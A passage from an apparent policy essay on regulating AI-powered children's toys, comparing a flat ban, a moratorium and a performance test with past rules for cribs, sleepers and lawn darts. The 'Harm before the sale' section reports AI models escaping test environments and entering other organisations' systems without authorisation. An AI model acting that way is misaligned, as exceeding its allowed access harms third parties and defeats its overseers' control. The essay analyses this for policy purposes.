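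Safety tests also go out of date. The federal crib rules were nearly 30 years old when the CPSC replaced them, which was far too long, but cribs built in 2010 could still fail in most of the same ways as cribs built in 1980. AI models change faster. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates them, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, as Schlangen reports in Reason. At that rate, a test that would have stayed difficult for two years stays difficult for one. The estimate covers one company and one sort of task, and a toy's tendency to talk about sex may not change as quickly. But if a legislature wrote today's test questions into a statute, they would be designed for outdated models by the time the law took effect. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that AI models went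 from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years, which is how long California's toy moratorium lasts.

Statutes can deal with this by fixing the goal and leaving the questions to someone who can revise them. American law does this for baby products, where a revised ASTM standard becomes binding after 180 days unless the CPSC objects. That is slow for AI, but a shorter period would give the regulator less time to spot a weakening that industry had slipped in, which the sleeper standard shows can happen.

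### Harm before the sale

AI models have already caused trouble during testing, whereas a crib hurts nobody while it is still in the factory. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed testing incidents of their own, according to Mascellino.

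Conditions on sale do not address risks that arise before a company sells its AI model. That is why the White House signatories promised to monitor models during training, Sanders and Casar want to see plans before development starts, and Amodei wants evaluators working inside the companies. These proposals may be wise, but the cases of lawn darts, sleepers and vapes provide no evidence about them. A closer comparison is with laboratories that handle dangerous germs, where the government licenses the work itself.

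### A rule for AI toys, written three ways

For a toy, the analogy with ordinary products is at its strongest. It comes in a box, shops sell it, and the buyer is a parent. Imagine a legislature that wants to stop toys from talking to young children about sex, knives and matches. It could write:

1. *Flat ban.* Nobody may sell a toy that holds AI-generated conversations.
2. *Moratorium.* Nobody may sell such a toy until 1 January 2031. A named agency must publish a draft test within one year and a final test within two, and from then on any toy that passes may go on sale.
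3. *Performance test.* A maker may sell such a toy once an outside laboratory, chosen by the agency, has tested it with the model that it will use in homes. The maker must have it tested again whenever the model changes.

California's SB 867 lies between the first two, since it has the end date but no test. The table lists the likely responses to each version. "Evidence" means the response has been observed in AI products or AI rules. "Analogy" means it happened with other products and might happen here.

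| Rule | Likely response | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ban | Large shops stop selling the toys | Analogy: lawn darts, sleepers |
| Flat ban | Parents of small children buy ordinary toys | Analogy: crib bumpers |
| Flat ban | Some sellers put the voice in a phone app or call the toy a learning aid | Analogy: sleepers sold as soothers |
| Flat ban | Makers do no safety work for this market | Analogy: baby walkers in Canada |
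| Moratorium | Makers start designing to the draft test | Analogy: dive sticks |
| Moratorium | The agency finishes late | Evidence: the EU's high-risk rules |
| Performance test | Makers fix the faults that testers look for | Evidence: Kumma, though Alilo's bunny failed again |
| Performance test | Makers neglect other faults | Analogy: flame retardants in sleepwear |
| Performance test | Makers change the model after passing | Partly evidence: FoloToy swapped suppliers, but had no approval to lose |

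A flat ban costs little to administer, and it would work well if the legislature cares only about very young children, who lose little without a talking toy. It works less well as the age limit rises, because older children may switch to a chatbot on a phone, which the ban does not cover. No one has measured how many would switch.

The moratorium's effect depends on what happens if the agency misses its deadline, a provision drafters can easily leave out. If the ban lapses, careful firms gain nothing over careless ones, as under SB 867. If the ban continues until a test exists, an underfunded agency can turn it into a flat ban by never writing the test. The CPSC wrote its crib standard in about two years, but it started from an existing industry standard. The EU had no such starting point for AI and fell behind schedule. The law could protect makers by letting them use the draft test if the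 final one is late.

The performance test is the version most likely to get safer toys designed, and the hardest to run. The Kumma case suggests that a maker will quickly fix problems an outside group has found. It also suggests that the test questions should stay secret and change often, since FoloToy knew which subjects the testers would raise. A laboratory could run the 3,000 simulated conversations before a toy goes on sale, then repeat them every few months on toys bought from shops, to catch a maker that had quietly moved to a cheaper model. Retesting should be quick enough that a maker has no reason to delay a safety fix, which probably means allowing urgent fixes to be released before they are tested.

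This rule would not cover the harm that worries many paediatricians most, the effect of years of friendship with a machine. No laboratory can test for that quickly. If the legislature thinks this is the greater danger, the problem with a performance test is that it would let the toys into homes with an official pass before anyone knew their long-term effects, and parents might assume the pass covers more than it does. Viscusi made the same complaint about child-resistant caps. A legislature could combine the rules by age, with a ban for toddlers and a test for older children, but sellers who now label toys for three-year-olds as suitable for ages 16 to 18 could also mislabel them to avoid the ban.
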